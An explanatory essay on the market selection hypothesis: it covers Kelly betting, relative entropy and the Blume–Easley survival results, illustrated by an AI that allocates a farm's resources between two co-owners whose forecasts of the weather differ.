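# The market selection hypothesis: do accurate forecasters end up with the wealth, and with an AI's priorities?

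## What is the market selection hypothesis, and what has it to do with an AI that serves several people?

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets shift wealth to traders with more accurate beliefs until only those traders matter for prices. When people who disagree about the future trade, they are in effect betting against one another. Those who misjudge the odds lose on average, and over a long enough run their money goes to those who judged better. Economists have used the idea since the 1950s to defend the convenient assumption that firms and investors behave rationally, and since the 1990s they have worked out mathematically when it holds. The same mathematics arises, without any market, when an AI acts for several people who disagree.

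Suppose Ruth and Omar own a farm together, and one AI system runs it for them. They are the AI's principals, the people on whose behalf it acts. They want different things: Ruth cares about the orchard and Omar about the wheat, and money spent on one is lost to the other. They also expect different things. Every spring is either wet or dry, and Omar thinks the chance of a wet one is 0.8, while Ruth thinks it is 0.5. (The true chance is 0.6, though neither of them knows that.)

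If Ruth and Omar only wanted different things, the AI could settle on a fixed split, say half and half. But they also disagree about the weather, so both prefer, beforehand, a plan under which the AI favours the wheat after a wet spring and the orchard after a dry one. Omar thinks dry years are rare, so he will happily give up part of his share in them for a bigger share in wet years, and Ruth is happy to take the other side. Under the best plans of this kind, these shifts accumulate from year to year, and the AI's priorities drift towards whichever owner has given higher probabilities to what actually happened. If this continues, does one of them end up with everything?

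### From firms to investors

Economists first asked a question like this about firms. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected to the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. A firm that cannot foresee the future chooses between distributions of possible outcomes, he argued, and there is no such thing as a "maximum" distribution. But firms that make profits stay in business and those that make losses disappear, so an economist can predict which kind of firm will survive without assuming that any firm knew what it was doing. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be moving.

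Alchian acknowledged that this proves little. Profit goes to the firm that beats its actual rivals, and those rivals may be very bad. In a race, he wrote, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". On the farm, Ruth only needs to be less wrong about the weather than Omar.

He also thought luck played a large part, and illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off, and each pair tosses coins once a second for eight hours a day until the two players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have had no foresight at all, and the AI can learn very little about Omar from three wet springs in a row. Nobody in Borel's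 game has an edge, though. Over enough repetitions even a small edge will outweigh luck, which is why the later theorems concern the long run.

Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that natural selection among firms "helps to validate" the assumption that firms maximise profits. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, Cornell economists who proved several of the main results on selection, quote the essay in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Alchian had not gone that far, since selection cannot pick out profit-maximisers if there are none. Stephen Enke had tried to close this gap in 1951 by arguing that only firms close to the optimum will last where competition is intense enough. Economists still read Alchian both ways. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists celebrate his article as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists cherish it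 as a defence of maximisation.

Among investors, the market selects for skill at forecasting. Paul Cootner gave the clearest early version of this idea in 1964. In a passage that Blume and Easley quote, he wrote that if some group of traders consistently forecast stock prices better than average, "they would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight", and prices would move closer to true values. Fama (1965) made a similar argument in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*. He argued that traders who are good at estimating what a share is really worth will sell when its price runs too high, and so burst bubbles early. He also argued that people who can consistently predict new information will usually make larger profits than people who can't. But Fama's account of bubbles only requires that there be enough skilled traders. The market selection hypothesis proper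 includes Cootner's further claim that their wealth grows.

People often credit Friedman with the investor version too. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, called this attribution incorrect, but a year later they credited him with it alongside Fama and Cootner. Friedman did come close to it in an essay on exchange rates, also from 1953. He argued that speculators can generally destabilise a currency only by selling when it is low and buying when it is high, which loses money, and that better speculators drive such people out.

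### What the terms mean

Cootner's remark is an intuition, and stating it precisely enough to prove requires some definitions. A trader's beliefs are the probabilities she assigns to future events, which may be wrong. Her utility is a number for how much she values what she consumes. It normally rises more slowly as she consumes more, so the tenth crate of apples adds less than the first. The risk aversion coefficient measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. At a coefficient of 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, doubling her consumption halves the value of a small additional amount. At 2, doubling cuts that value to a quarter, and she is warier of gambles because a loss hurts her much more than an equal gain pleases her.

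Her discount factor is how much she values next period's utility relative to this period's. At 0.95 a year, next year's utility counts for 95% of this year's, and a higher number means a more patient person. Her expected utility from a whole plan is then

U = E [ u(c₀) + β u(c₁) + β² u(c₂) + … ]

where c₀, c₁ and so on are her consumption in each period, u is her utility, β is her discount factor, and the expectation E uses her own beliefs, right or wrong.

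An Arrow security is a claim that pays 1 if a given state of the world occurs and nothing otherwise. Suppose the security for a wet spring costs 0.65 and the one for a dry spring costs 0.35 (ignoring interest). Omar expects to get 0.80 back from the wet claim, Ruth expects 0.50 back from the dry one, and each thinks the other is making a mistake. A market is complete if people can bet like this on any event, and so can move wealth to any future state, but real markets are far from complete.

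*The Market Organism*, by Blume and Easley, assumes that the total amount to consume never varies, so chance affects only who gets what. If everybody in such an economy holds the same beliefs, the price of each security equals the probability they assign to it. The correct price is the true probability, so 0.65 is correct if the event has a 65% chance of happening. On a real farm, the size of the harvest varies with the weather. People would then pay extra for claims that pay out in lean years, as insurance, and nobody could read the price directly as a forecast. The paper's result on who gets driven out requires only that the total stay within fixed bounds.

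A plan is ex ante Pareto optimal if no alternative plan looks better to one person and no worse to the others, each judging by their own beliefs beforehand. A permanent half-and-half split on the farm fails this test, because both owners prefer a plan that leans with the weather. Every plan that passes it maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities,

w(Ruth) × U(Ruth) + w(Omar) × U(Omar)

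for some choice of the numbers w. These are the priority weights: a principal's priority weight is the number by which the AI multiplies that principal's expected utility when it compares actions.

Pareto optimality is also what connects the market to the AI. Competitive trading in a complete market leads to a Pareto optimal allocation, and the theorems about selection start from there. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that in any Pareto optimal allocation of their model economy, discount factors and beliefs alone decide who lasts. Risk aversion drops out. It makes no difference to this result how anyone arrived at the allocation. An AI that works out a Pareto optimal plan for Ruth and Omar and carries it out, with no prices and no trades, faces the same equations as the market would. (The fit is closest when each principal cares only about their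 own share, as traders in the model do. If Ruth also enjoyed looking at the wheat, she could lose all her priority weight and still be fairly content.)

A trader vanishes if her share of consumption or wealth tends to zero, and survives otherwise. Vanishing is a limit, so Omar could vanish and still own a small part of the farm every year. Blume and Easley count a trader as a survivor if she gets a decent share infinitely often, even if this happens so rarely that the fraction of time she does well tends to zero. They call such a survivor negligible.

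### Measuring how wrong a forecast is

Ruth says 0.5, Omar says 0.8, and the truth is 0.6. Both are wrong, and the theorems need a number for how wrong. The number is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler distance: the average log-score that a forecaster loses per observation against the true probabilities. A forecaster's log-score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. If the true chance of a wet spring is p and the forecast is q, the average loss is

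p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The table works this out for Ruth, for Omar and for a neighbour who happens to say 0.6.

| Forecast of a wet spring | Wet springs | Dry springs | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (the neighbour) | 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.6) = 0 | 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.4) = 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (Ruth) | 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.1094 | 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.0893 | about 0.020 |
| 0.8 (Omar) | 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.1726 | 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.2773 | about 0.105 |

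Omar's forecast is off by 0.2 and Ruth's by 0.1, yet he loses about five times as much per spring. His trouble is the dry years. He gives them a probability of 0.2 and they come four times in ten. (A forecaster who gave them a probability of zero would have an infinite loss the first time one came. Blume and Easley leave such traders out of their model on the grounds that they would not survive anyway.)

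Omar does better than Ruth in most years but falls behind her over time. We can see this from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability another gave to it. In a wet year the ratio of Omar to Ruth is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and in a dry year it is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Over ten typical years, six wet and four dry, these multiply to 1.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.43, so Omar finishes with less than half of his starting position relative to Ruth's. The average logarithm of the ratio is −0.085 a year, which is Ruth's relative entropy minus Omar's.

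Economists use relative entropy here because of that subtraction. In the simplest market in *The Market Organism*, traders have logarithmic utility and equal patience, and they split their investments in proportion to their beliefs (the Kelly rule). In each period, the ratio of two traders' wealth is multiplied by their likelihood ratio, so the gap between their relative entropies gives the average speed at which one falls behind the other.

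### Averaging, learning and selection

A market can produce accurate prices without selection. Blume and Easley distinguish selection from two other ways this can happen, which people tend to confuse when they say that "the market knows" something.

One is averaging. In the same simple market, the price of a security is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If Ruth and Omar start out equally rich, a claim on a wet spring costs 0.65, the price in the earlier example. As a forecast, 0.65 has a relative entropy of about 0.005, roughly a quarter of Ruth's. The price is more accurate than either trader's forecast because one guesses too low and the other too high. If both had guessed too high, averaging would have helped much less.

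Traders can also learn from prices. Ruth might notice that wet claims cost more than she thinks they are worth, suspect that somebody knows something about springs, and raise her estimate. Such learning, the subject of a very large literature on rational expectations, can interfere with selection. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices reveal everything that anyone knows, being better informed brings no advantage. Blume and Easley therefore rule out learning in this model by giving each trader a fixed belief, to isolate the effect of selection.

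Selection shifts wealth between people without changing their beliefs. As Ruth and Omar keep betting, Omar's share of the wealth shrinks over the years, and the price of a wet claim falls from 0.65 towards Ruth's 0.5. The price becomes a worse forecast because Ruth's and Omar's errors no longer offset each other. If the neighbour who says 0.6 joins the market with any stake, however small, the neighbour's share of the wealth tends to one in the long run and the price goes to 0.6.

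## Why does betting in proportion to accurate beliefs win in the long run?

The neighbour wins because people bet again with what they have won, so gains and losses multiply. A bet that is profitable on average can still ruin somebody who keeps making it, so accurate forecasters come out ahead only if they also stake the right amounts.

### Growth and profit

John Kelly worked out how much to bet in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), while trying to measure the value of a noisy telephone wire to someone who sends uncoded messages over it. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before anyone else has them. The teams are evenly matched, so the gambler can still bet at even money. If the wire never makes mistakes, he should bet everything he has, and he doubles his money each time.

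Suppose instead that the wire is right six times in ten. Betting everything on each game still gives the gambler the highest expected capital, which grows by 20% a game and reaches about 6.2 times his starting capital after ten games. But by then he has a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times his starting capital and a 99.4% chance of having nothing. If he keeps betting this way indefinitely, he goes broke with probability one.

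So let him bet a fraction f of his capital each time. After W wins and L losses he has (1 + f)ᵂ × (1 − f)ᴸ times his starting money. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and by the law of large numbers the average growth per game settles at

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

This is largest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. In general, at even money, he should bet a fraction of his wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

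| Fraction bet | Expected profit per game | Average log growth per game | Capital after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.015 | 4.5 times |
| 20% | 4% | 0.020 | 7.5 times |
| 40% | 8% | −0.002 | 0.8 times |
| 100% | 20% | minus infinity | 0 |

When the gambler stakes 40% of his capital on each game, he loses money over a typical hundred games, even though every bet is favourable. One win and one loss together multiply his capital by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so he needs many more wins than losses just to stay level. In this example, staking more than about 39% typically loses money in the long run.

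Kelly insisted that he used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, not because of an assumption about how much the gambler values money. He gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler's profits add instead of multiplying, so he should put his dollar on whatever has the highest expected profit. Kelly also admitted that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with being rich.

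Kelly had only compared his gambler with others who bet a fixed fraction. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, allowed any strategy, including ones that change with past results. He proved that the ratio of the Kelly bettor's fortune to that of anyone whose strategy doesn't approach the Kelly rule grows without limit. The Kelly bettor also reaches a very large target sooner, on average, than anyone else. For a fixed number of coin tosses, another strategy can have a better chance of hitting a given target, but Breiman showed that this advantage shrinks to zero as the number of tosses grows. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* later extended these results from bets with finitely many outcomes to much more general ones.

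### Betting at a posted price

A price is another way of quoting odds. Say a wet claim costs m and a dry claim costs 1 − m. A trader puts a share a of her money into wet claims and the rest into dry claims. A wet spring multiplies her money by a/m and a dry one by (1 − a)/(1 − m), so if the true chance of a wet spring is p, her average log growth is

p × ln(a/m) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − m))

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives p/a = (1 − p)/(1 − a), so a = p. She should split her money in proportion to the true probabilities, whatever the value of m. This surprised Kelly, who wrote that "the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!" The rule is the same as before, because if both claims cost 0.5 and she puts 60% on wet and 40% on dry, 40% on each side cancels and leaves a net bet of 20% on wet. The rule requires a bookmaker who takes no cut. Otherwise cancelling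 bets costs money, and the gambler should keep some cash back and pay attention to the odds.

In practice she doesn't know p. If she believes b and bets accordingly, her growth is the relative entropy of the price minus the relative entropy of her own forecast. Her money grows on average if her forecast is better than the price, and shrinks if it is worse. At a price of 0.5, the neighbour's money grows by 0.020 a spring, which is the relative entropy of Ruth's 0.5 forecast.

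### When the bettors set the price

Breiman's gambler bets against an "infinitely wealthy friend" who matches any bet at the same odds forever. The neighbour, by contrast, wins money only from Ruth and Omar, and the price moves as they get poorer.

This happens in Blume and Easley's simplest market, where traders have logarithmic utility and equal patience. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each trader can decide how much to save separately from how to invest it. Everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth, equal to the discount factor, and invests it by the Kelly rule. A trader with a share r of total wealth therefore also has a share r of everything invested. She believes a wet spring has probability b.

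A wet claim and a dry claim together cost 1 and pay 1, so for every unit of money invested there is exactly one wet claim. A trader spends r × b of that money on wet claims and gets r × b/m of them. These amounts must add up to 1 across all traders, which means that

m = r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + r₃b₃ + …

The price of a wet claim, m, is the average of the traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth, so it cost 0.65 when Ruth and Omar were equally rich. If a trader has a share r of the wealth and gives a wet spring probability b, their new share is r × b/m after a wet spring and r × (1 − b)/(1 − m) after a dry one. When we divide one trader's new share by another's, m cancels. The ratio of their wealth is therefore multiplied by b₁/b₂ after a wet spring or (1 − b₁)/(1 − b₂) after a dry one, which is their likelihood ratio. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) show in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* that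 the price cancels in the same way for any complete set of assets, even if traders change their split from one period to the next. They also point out that anyone who keeps betting nothing on an outcome that can happen will eventually lose all their wealth, and that always chasing the highest expected profit leads traders to bet this way.

Suppose a statistician who never trades thinks one of the forecasters has the right model but isn't sure which, and gives each a probability r. After a wet spring, she applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each r by that forecaster's b and dividing by the total, r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + …, so that the probabilities add up to one again. That total is the price, and her new probabilities are the new wealth shares. The price of a wet claim is also the probability she would give to a wet spring next year. In this sense, as Blume and Easley write, "The market is a Bayesian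 learner," although no trader in it has learned anything.

In evolutionary theory, the replicator equation describes how a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its fitness relative to the average. It is the same as r × b/m, with b as fitness and m as the average. Norman shows that consumption shares also follow this equation when utility is logarithmic.

### Five springs on the farm

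Suppose Ruth (0.5), Omar (0.8) and the neighbour (0.6) each start with a third of the wealth, and three of the next five springs are wet.

| Spring | Neighbour | Ruth | Omar | Price of next wet claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.633 |
| 1: wet | 31.6% | 26.3% | 42.1% | 0.658 |
| 2: wet | 28.8% | 20.0% | 51.2% | 0.682 |
| 3: dry | 36.3% | 31.5% | 32.2% | 0.633 |
| 4: wet | 34.4% | 24.9% | 40.7% | 0.657 |
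| 5: dry | 40.1% | 36.2% | 23.7% | 0.611 |

In the first spring Omar puts 80% of his money into wet claims at 0.633. The spring is wet, so his share of the total wealth rises from 1/3 to 1/3 × 0.8/0.633, or 42.1%. After two wet springs he owns more than half. The neighbour's share falls in every wet spring, even though the neighbour's forecast is exactly right. This is because the price is above 0.6, so the neighbour holds more dry claims than the average trader does. But Omar loses a large part of his wealth in each dry spring.

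Any five years with three wet springs would produce the same final row, whatever their order, just as a Bayesian's final probabilities don't depend on the order of the evidence. The neighbour's lead over Ruth is still small after five springs, but after a hundred, sixty of them wet, the neighbour would own about 88% of the total.

### Accurate traders who lose anyway

Everyone so far has followed the Kelly rule, and people have no particular duty to do so. Blume and Easley (1992), in *Evolution and market behavior*, asked what happens when traders follow all sorts of rules for saving and investing, whether or not a rational person would choose them. (They had coined the phrase "market selection hypothesis" themselves, according to Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, after they began thinking about the question in 1981.)

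They found that if one trader's rule gives the highest expected growth in wealth share whatever the market conditions, that trader ends up with all the wealth, and prices settle where they would be if nobody else were trading. When everybody saves the same fraction, the fastest-growing rule is the one that divides money among assets in proportions closest to the true probabilities, measured by relative entropy. A trader's beliefs affect her wealth only through how she divides her money. So a trader with accurate beliefs who doesn't bet in proportion to them can lose to somebody with worse beliefs, even if her rule is rational given her tastes.

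Suppose Ruth owns nearly all the wealth, so a wet claim costs about 0.5, and three small traders join her. Each saves the same fraction as Ruth and picks the split that maximises the expected utility of next year's wealth. Dina and Farah both know that the true chance is 0.6. Dina has a risk aversion coefficient of 1/3, so she is willing to take big gambles, and Farah has a coefficient of 2. Jonas is as cautious as Farah but wrongly believes the chance is 0.69.

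| Trader | Belief | Risk aversion coefficient | Share put on wet | Average log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Dina | 0.6 | 1/3 | 77% | −0.053 |
| Farah | 0.6 | 2 | 55% | 0.015 |
| Jonas | 0.69 | 2 | 60% | 0.020 |

Dina's average profit is the highest in the table, about 11% a spring, and she is getting exactly the gambles she wants. But she is overbetting, like the gambler who staked 40% on every game, so she loses ground to Ruth, whose forecast is wrong. The poorer she starts, the likelier it is that she vanishes. (If Dina had begun with nearly all the wealth, the price would have been close to 0.6, she would have had little to gamble on, and Ruth would have been the one to lose.)

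Farah's caution puts her split somewhere between her belief and the price, so she never loses to the market as a whole, but her wealth grows more slowly than it could. Jonas overtakes her because his two departures from the Kelly rule cancel. He overestimates the chance of a wet spring but is too cautious to act on that belief fully, so he ends up with the ideal split.

Bradford De Long and three colleagues showed in 1990 that traders with wrong beliefs can earn higher expected returns because they take more risk, and argued in 1991 that overconfident traders can come to dominate a market. Blume and Easley reply that expected returns don't determine who survives, as Dina's case illustrates. They also object that the 1991 model fixes prices from outside, so its traders aren't really trading with one another. Jonas's success also depends on a price fixed from outside. If he came to own nearly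 everything, the price would rise to 0.69, and Farah would start winning money from him.

All of these examples require everyone to save the same fraction whatever they expect. Sandroni showed in 2000 that when equally patient traders choose their own saving in a complete market, and some of them have accurate beliefs, only those traders last, whatever their attitude to risk. Blume and Easley (2010) note in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* that selection can still fail where consumption grows too quickly.

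### How well do the prices forecast?

Prediction markets, where people trade claims on events such as elections, come closest to the simple market above. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) compared the prices in these markets with the best trader. Earlier work had mostly compared them with the average trader, which is a much easier test.

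They measured the market's regret, meaning how far the total log-score of its prices falls short of the best trader's in hindsight. The bound they prove is very short:

regret ≤ ln(1/r)

where r is the best trader's share of the wealth at the start. The proof is short too. A Kelly bettor's final share is r times the probability she gave to everything that happened, divided by the probability the prices gave to it. No share can be larger than one, so the prices can't have given the actual history less than r times her probability.

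On the farm, the neighbour starts with a third of the money, so the prices' total log-score can never be more than ln 3 (about 1.10) below the neighbour's, however many springs pass. After the five springs in the table, it is 0.18 below. If the best trader started with a millionth of the money, the limit would be 13.8, which is large over ten rounds but small over ten thousand. The theorem does not require that anyone's beliefs be true or that events follow a stable pattern, and it holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. The prices may still be poor forecasts, because even the best trader may forecast badly.

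Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth, each with a fixed belief about an event's probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. The true probability was 0.5. Over 150 rounds, the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely. After 15 rounds, the event had happened 10 times, and most of the wealth belonged to bettors whose beliefs were near two thirds. The distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the one a Bayesian would have calculated from a uniform prior.

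There is an awkward question underneath all this, which is why these people are betting at all. If everybody is rational and knows that everybody else is, the price should be at least as informative as any one person's belief, and the right stake is zero. Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that people do in fact agree to disagree. But they also study a halfway position. Many practical gamblers stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount, usually because the full amount feels too volatile. The paper shows that this is the same as betting the full amount with a belief of

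λ × own belief + (1 − λ) × price

This makes sense for somebody who takes the price as evidence. If Ruth has watched 10 springs and thinks the price reflects another 40, she should set λ to 10/50, or 0.2.

When all 100 simulated bettors used λ = 0.2, the prices got worse. They kept swinging after the observed frequency had settled down, because wealth stayed more spread out among people with different beliefs and each new result could still move the price substantially. The prices fitted a frequency in which each event's weight fell by 4% a round, so an event 17 rounds back counted half as much as a new one.

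Caution of this kind can also make prices more accurate. In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, some traders let their beliefs depend partly on the market consensus, which can then become more accurate than the most accurate trader. Suppose the neighbour leaves the farm and Ruth and Omar each bet a fifth of the Kelly amount. When the price is about 0.59, Ruth bets as if she believed 0.57 and Omar as if he believed 0.63. Those errors cost them about the same, so neither gains on the other. If the price drifts up, Ruth starts to gain and pulls it back down, and if it drifts down, Omar pulls it up. With full Kelly bets, the price would have gone to Ruth's 0.5. In the simulation, somebody always held a belief close to the truth, so spreading wealth among more traders only added noise. Neither Ruth nor Omar holds such a belief, so the price is more accurate if both stay in the market.

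## When do markets drive out inaccurate traders whatever their attitude to risk?

Dina knew the true chance of a wet spring and still lost ground to Ruth, who had it wrong. That example assumed everyone saved the same fraction of their wealth, whatever return they expected, but people usually save more or less as their prospects change. If traders can choose how much to save and can bet on anything they like, and all are equally patient, Dina beats Ruth, and so does anyone else who knows the truth, however bold or cautious they are.

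### Traders who choose their own saving

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that markets drive out inaccurate traders whatever their attitude to risk in an economy of "Lucas trees", a standard model of asset prices in which people own shares in trees and live on the fruit. Nobody knows how large the next harvest will be, and the traders disagree about it. As the accurate traders take over, prices approach what they would be if everybody knew the true probabilities.

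*Speculation and Survival in Financial Markets* (Kováč, 2005) gives two reasons why inaccurate traders lose in this economy. They pick the wrong assets, so they collect less fruit, and they misjudge what assets will sell for later, so they lose money when they trade. To find out whether the trading losses alone would drive them out, Kováč built a model with a single risky asset that pays out once, at the end. Until then, traders only see public signals about the likely size of the payout. Given enough signals, the traders with worse beliefs still end up with almost nothing.

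That result requires traders to know how the next signal will change their own beliefs and the price, but they don't need to look further ahead. Kováč also considered naive traders, who act as if no more signals were coming. If their beliefs never change, they buy one portfolio at the start, never trade again, and all survive. These traders lose nothing from wrong beliefs while signals are arriving because they don't keep betting on those beliefs.

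Sandroni's model requires traders to have a lot of foresight. To plan her saving, Ruth has to know what a wet claim will cost in twenty years, which depends on who is rich by then. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley admit that such traders must either observe or forecast how wealth is distributed, which they call "a bit of a stretch".

Blume and Easley's own 2006 theorem avoids the difficulty because it starts from a Pareto optimal allocation instead of from trading. It also lets people differ in patience.

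### What the theorem assumes

The conditions are easier to remember with the job that each one does.

- The market is complete. This guarantees that trading leads to a Pareto optimal allocation. An allocation that is already Pareto optimal doesn't need it.
- The total amount to consume always stays between two fixed positive numbers. The upper one stops anybody from becoming so rich that extra consumption is worth nothing to them, and the lower one ensures that there is always something for somebody to live on.
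- Marginal utility, the value of a small extra amount of consumption, grows without limit as consumption nears zero. Economists call this an Inada condition. It means that a good plan never leaves anyone with a positive priority weight with exactly nothing.
- Everybody gives a positive probability to everything that can happen.

The market also has finitely many traders, and each trader's utility adds up over time, as in the earlier formula for U. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) shows that attitudes to risk can matter again if the market contains a continuum of different beliefs.

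### From a weighted sum to a survival index

The proof is short, and Blume and Easley give a version of it in *The Market Organism* for the simple case in which every period has the same odds. Take Omar and the neighbour, and suppose that they share the farm under a Pareto optimal plan, which maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities. Now pick one possible history of the weather, t springs long, and ask how much this sum would rise if Omar got one more crate of apples after that history. The answer has four factors: his weight, his discount factor β multiplied by itself t times, the probability P he gave to that history beforehand, and his marginal utility u′(c) at the amount he is already consuming. The same goes for the neighbour. If one of them added more to the sum than the other, the plan could be improved by moving a crate across, so at the best plan the two must be equal:

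w(O) × β(O)ᵗ × P(O) × u′(c(O)) = w(N) × β(N)ᵗ × P(N) × u′(c(N))

(Without the Inada condition, one of them might already be at zero with no more crates to give up, and the two sides could differ.) Dividing through gives

u′(c(O)) / u′(c(N)) = [w(N)/w(O)] × [β(N)/β(O)]ᵗ × [P(N)/P(O)]

On the right are a ratio of weights that never changes, a ratio of discount factors that compounds, and the likelihood ratio of the neighbour to Omar. Taking logarithms and dividing by t turns this into an average per spring:

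(1/t) × ln(w(N)/w(O)) + ln β(N) − ln β(O) + (1/t) × ln(P(N)/P(O))

As the years pass, the weights term shrinks to nothing, because a fixed number divided by t tends to zero. By the law of large numbers, the likelihood term tends to Omar's relative entropy minus the neighbour's, which is 0.105 minus zero. So the whole expression tends to

(ln β(N) − relative entropy of N) − (ln β(O) − relative entropy of O)

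Each bracket is one person's survival index, the log discount factor minus relative entropy. If all three people on the farm have a discount factor of 0.95, the neighbour's index is −0.051, Ruth's is −0.071 and Omar's is −0.156.

Because the neighbour's index is higher than Omar's, the ratio of Omar's marginal utility to the neighbour's grows without limit. Either Omar's marginal utility is going to infinity or the neighbour's is going to zero. The neighbour's can't go to zero, since the neighbour never consumes more than the whole harvest, and the harvest has a ceiling. So Omar's goes to infinity, which happens only if his consumption tends to zero. He vanishes, with probability one. (In an economy that keeps growing there is no ceiling, and this step can fail.)

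The argument works for any pair of people, so anyone whose index is below the highest vanishes. But having the highest index may not guarantee survival if two people with different beliefs tie for it. There is then no average drift between them, and more depends on chance and on who else is in the market.

In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley explain the result in terms of whole futures. Omar is certain that, over an infinite run of years, 80% of springs will be wet, so he trades away all his consumption in futures with any other long-run frequency for more in the futures he thinks possible. Ruth trades away her consumption in all futures except those with 50% wet springs, and the neighbour does the same for all except those with 60%. Each expects to keep everything, but 60% of springs turn out to be wet, so only the neighbour has any claims left.

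This picture doesn't help if the neighbour leaves, because Ruth and Omar both regard the actual future as impossible. The index still implies that Omar vanishes and Ruth takes the farm.

### Why attitudes to risk drop out

The right-hand side of the equation contains weights, discount factors and probabilities, but no utility functions. Omar's attitude to risk affects only how his marginal utility translates into consumption. If his consumption is c and his risk aversion coefficient is γ, his marginal utility is 1/c^γ. For any positive γ, this goes to infinity exactly when c goes to zero.

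A higher coefficient does slow the shift in consumption. Suppose that Ruth and the neighbour each start with half of a fixed total, are equally patient and have the same coefficient γ, and that 60% of springs are wet. The ratio of Ruth's consumption to the neighbour's is then the likelihood ratio raised to the power 1/γ.

| Risk aversion coefficient of both | Ruth's share after 100 springs | Ruth's share after 1,000 springs |
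|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2 in a billion |
| 2 | 27% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 40% | 1.8% |

Cautious people make smaller bets, so less wealth changes hands each year. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 5, Ruth would still have a comfortable share of the farm after a century of being wrong, but in every row of the table her share eventually goes to zero.

None of this explains how Dina manages to survive, since she is still overbetting. What changes now is her saving. The equation that ties marginal utilities together also tells us how fast each person's consumption grows. If Ruth owns nearly everything, a wet claim costs about 0.5 before discounting, and if everyone is equally patient, a small trader's average log growth in consumption is

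(Ruth's relative entropy − the trader's own relative entropy) / γ

For the traders in the earlier table, that growth splits into what their bets earn and what they gain or lose by choosing how much to save.

| Trader | Belief | Risk aversion coefficient | Growth from bets | Growth from saving more or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dina | 0.6 | 1/3 | −0.053 | +0.113 | 0.060 |
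| Farah | 0.6 | 2 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 0.010 |
| Jonas | 0.69 | 2 | 0.020 | −0.019 | 0.001 |

If Ruth and Dina share a discount factor of 0.85, Ruth saves 85% of her wealth each year and Dina saves about 95%. Dina sees a price of 0.5 for something she knows to be worth 0.6, and since she doesn't mind risk, she puts off spending to take advantage of the low price. Her extra saving more than makes up for her reckless bets. With a discount factor of 0.95, she would want to save more than all her wealth, so the price couldn't stay at 0.5.

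People with a coefficient above 1 do the opposite. When they think they have a good bet, they expect to be richer later and spend some of the gain now, so Farah saves slightly less than Ruth. Jonas saves even less because he overestimates how good his bets are. He overtook Farah in the earlier example, but here his overconfidence also makes him spend too much, and she beats him.

The total column has the same sign as the trader's advantage in accuracy over Ruth, whatever the coefficient of risk aversion. This fails when everyone has to save the same fraction of their wealth, as in Blume and Easley's 1992 model. Accurate traders could lose in that model because they couldn't change how much they saved to compensate for bets that were too large or too small.

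### Why the result needs no market

The derivation contains no prices, trades or initial ownership. In a market, what people own at the start determines their weights, but the weights don't affect the long-run comparison. If Omar and his neighbour have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor, and Omar's weight is 99 times the neighbour's, he starts out consuming 99 times as much. The neighbour still catches up after about 44 typical springs, since ln 99 divided by 0.105 is about 44.

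So an AI that carries out an ex ante Pareto optimal plan gets the same result as a market, if the other conditions hold. The plan also doesn't require traders to foresee future prices, because it doesn't use any. Somebody has to work out the plan, but Ruth only needs to state her beliefs and preferences truthfully.

A permanent half-and-half split isn't Pareto optimal, and it never shifts anything towards the neighbour. A market without the right securities can also produce an allocation that isn't Pareto optimal, and selection can then fail.

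### How much patience makes up for a bad forecast

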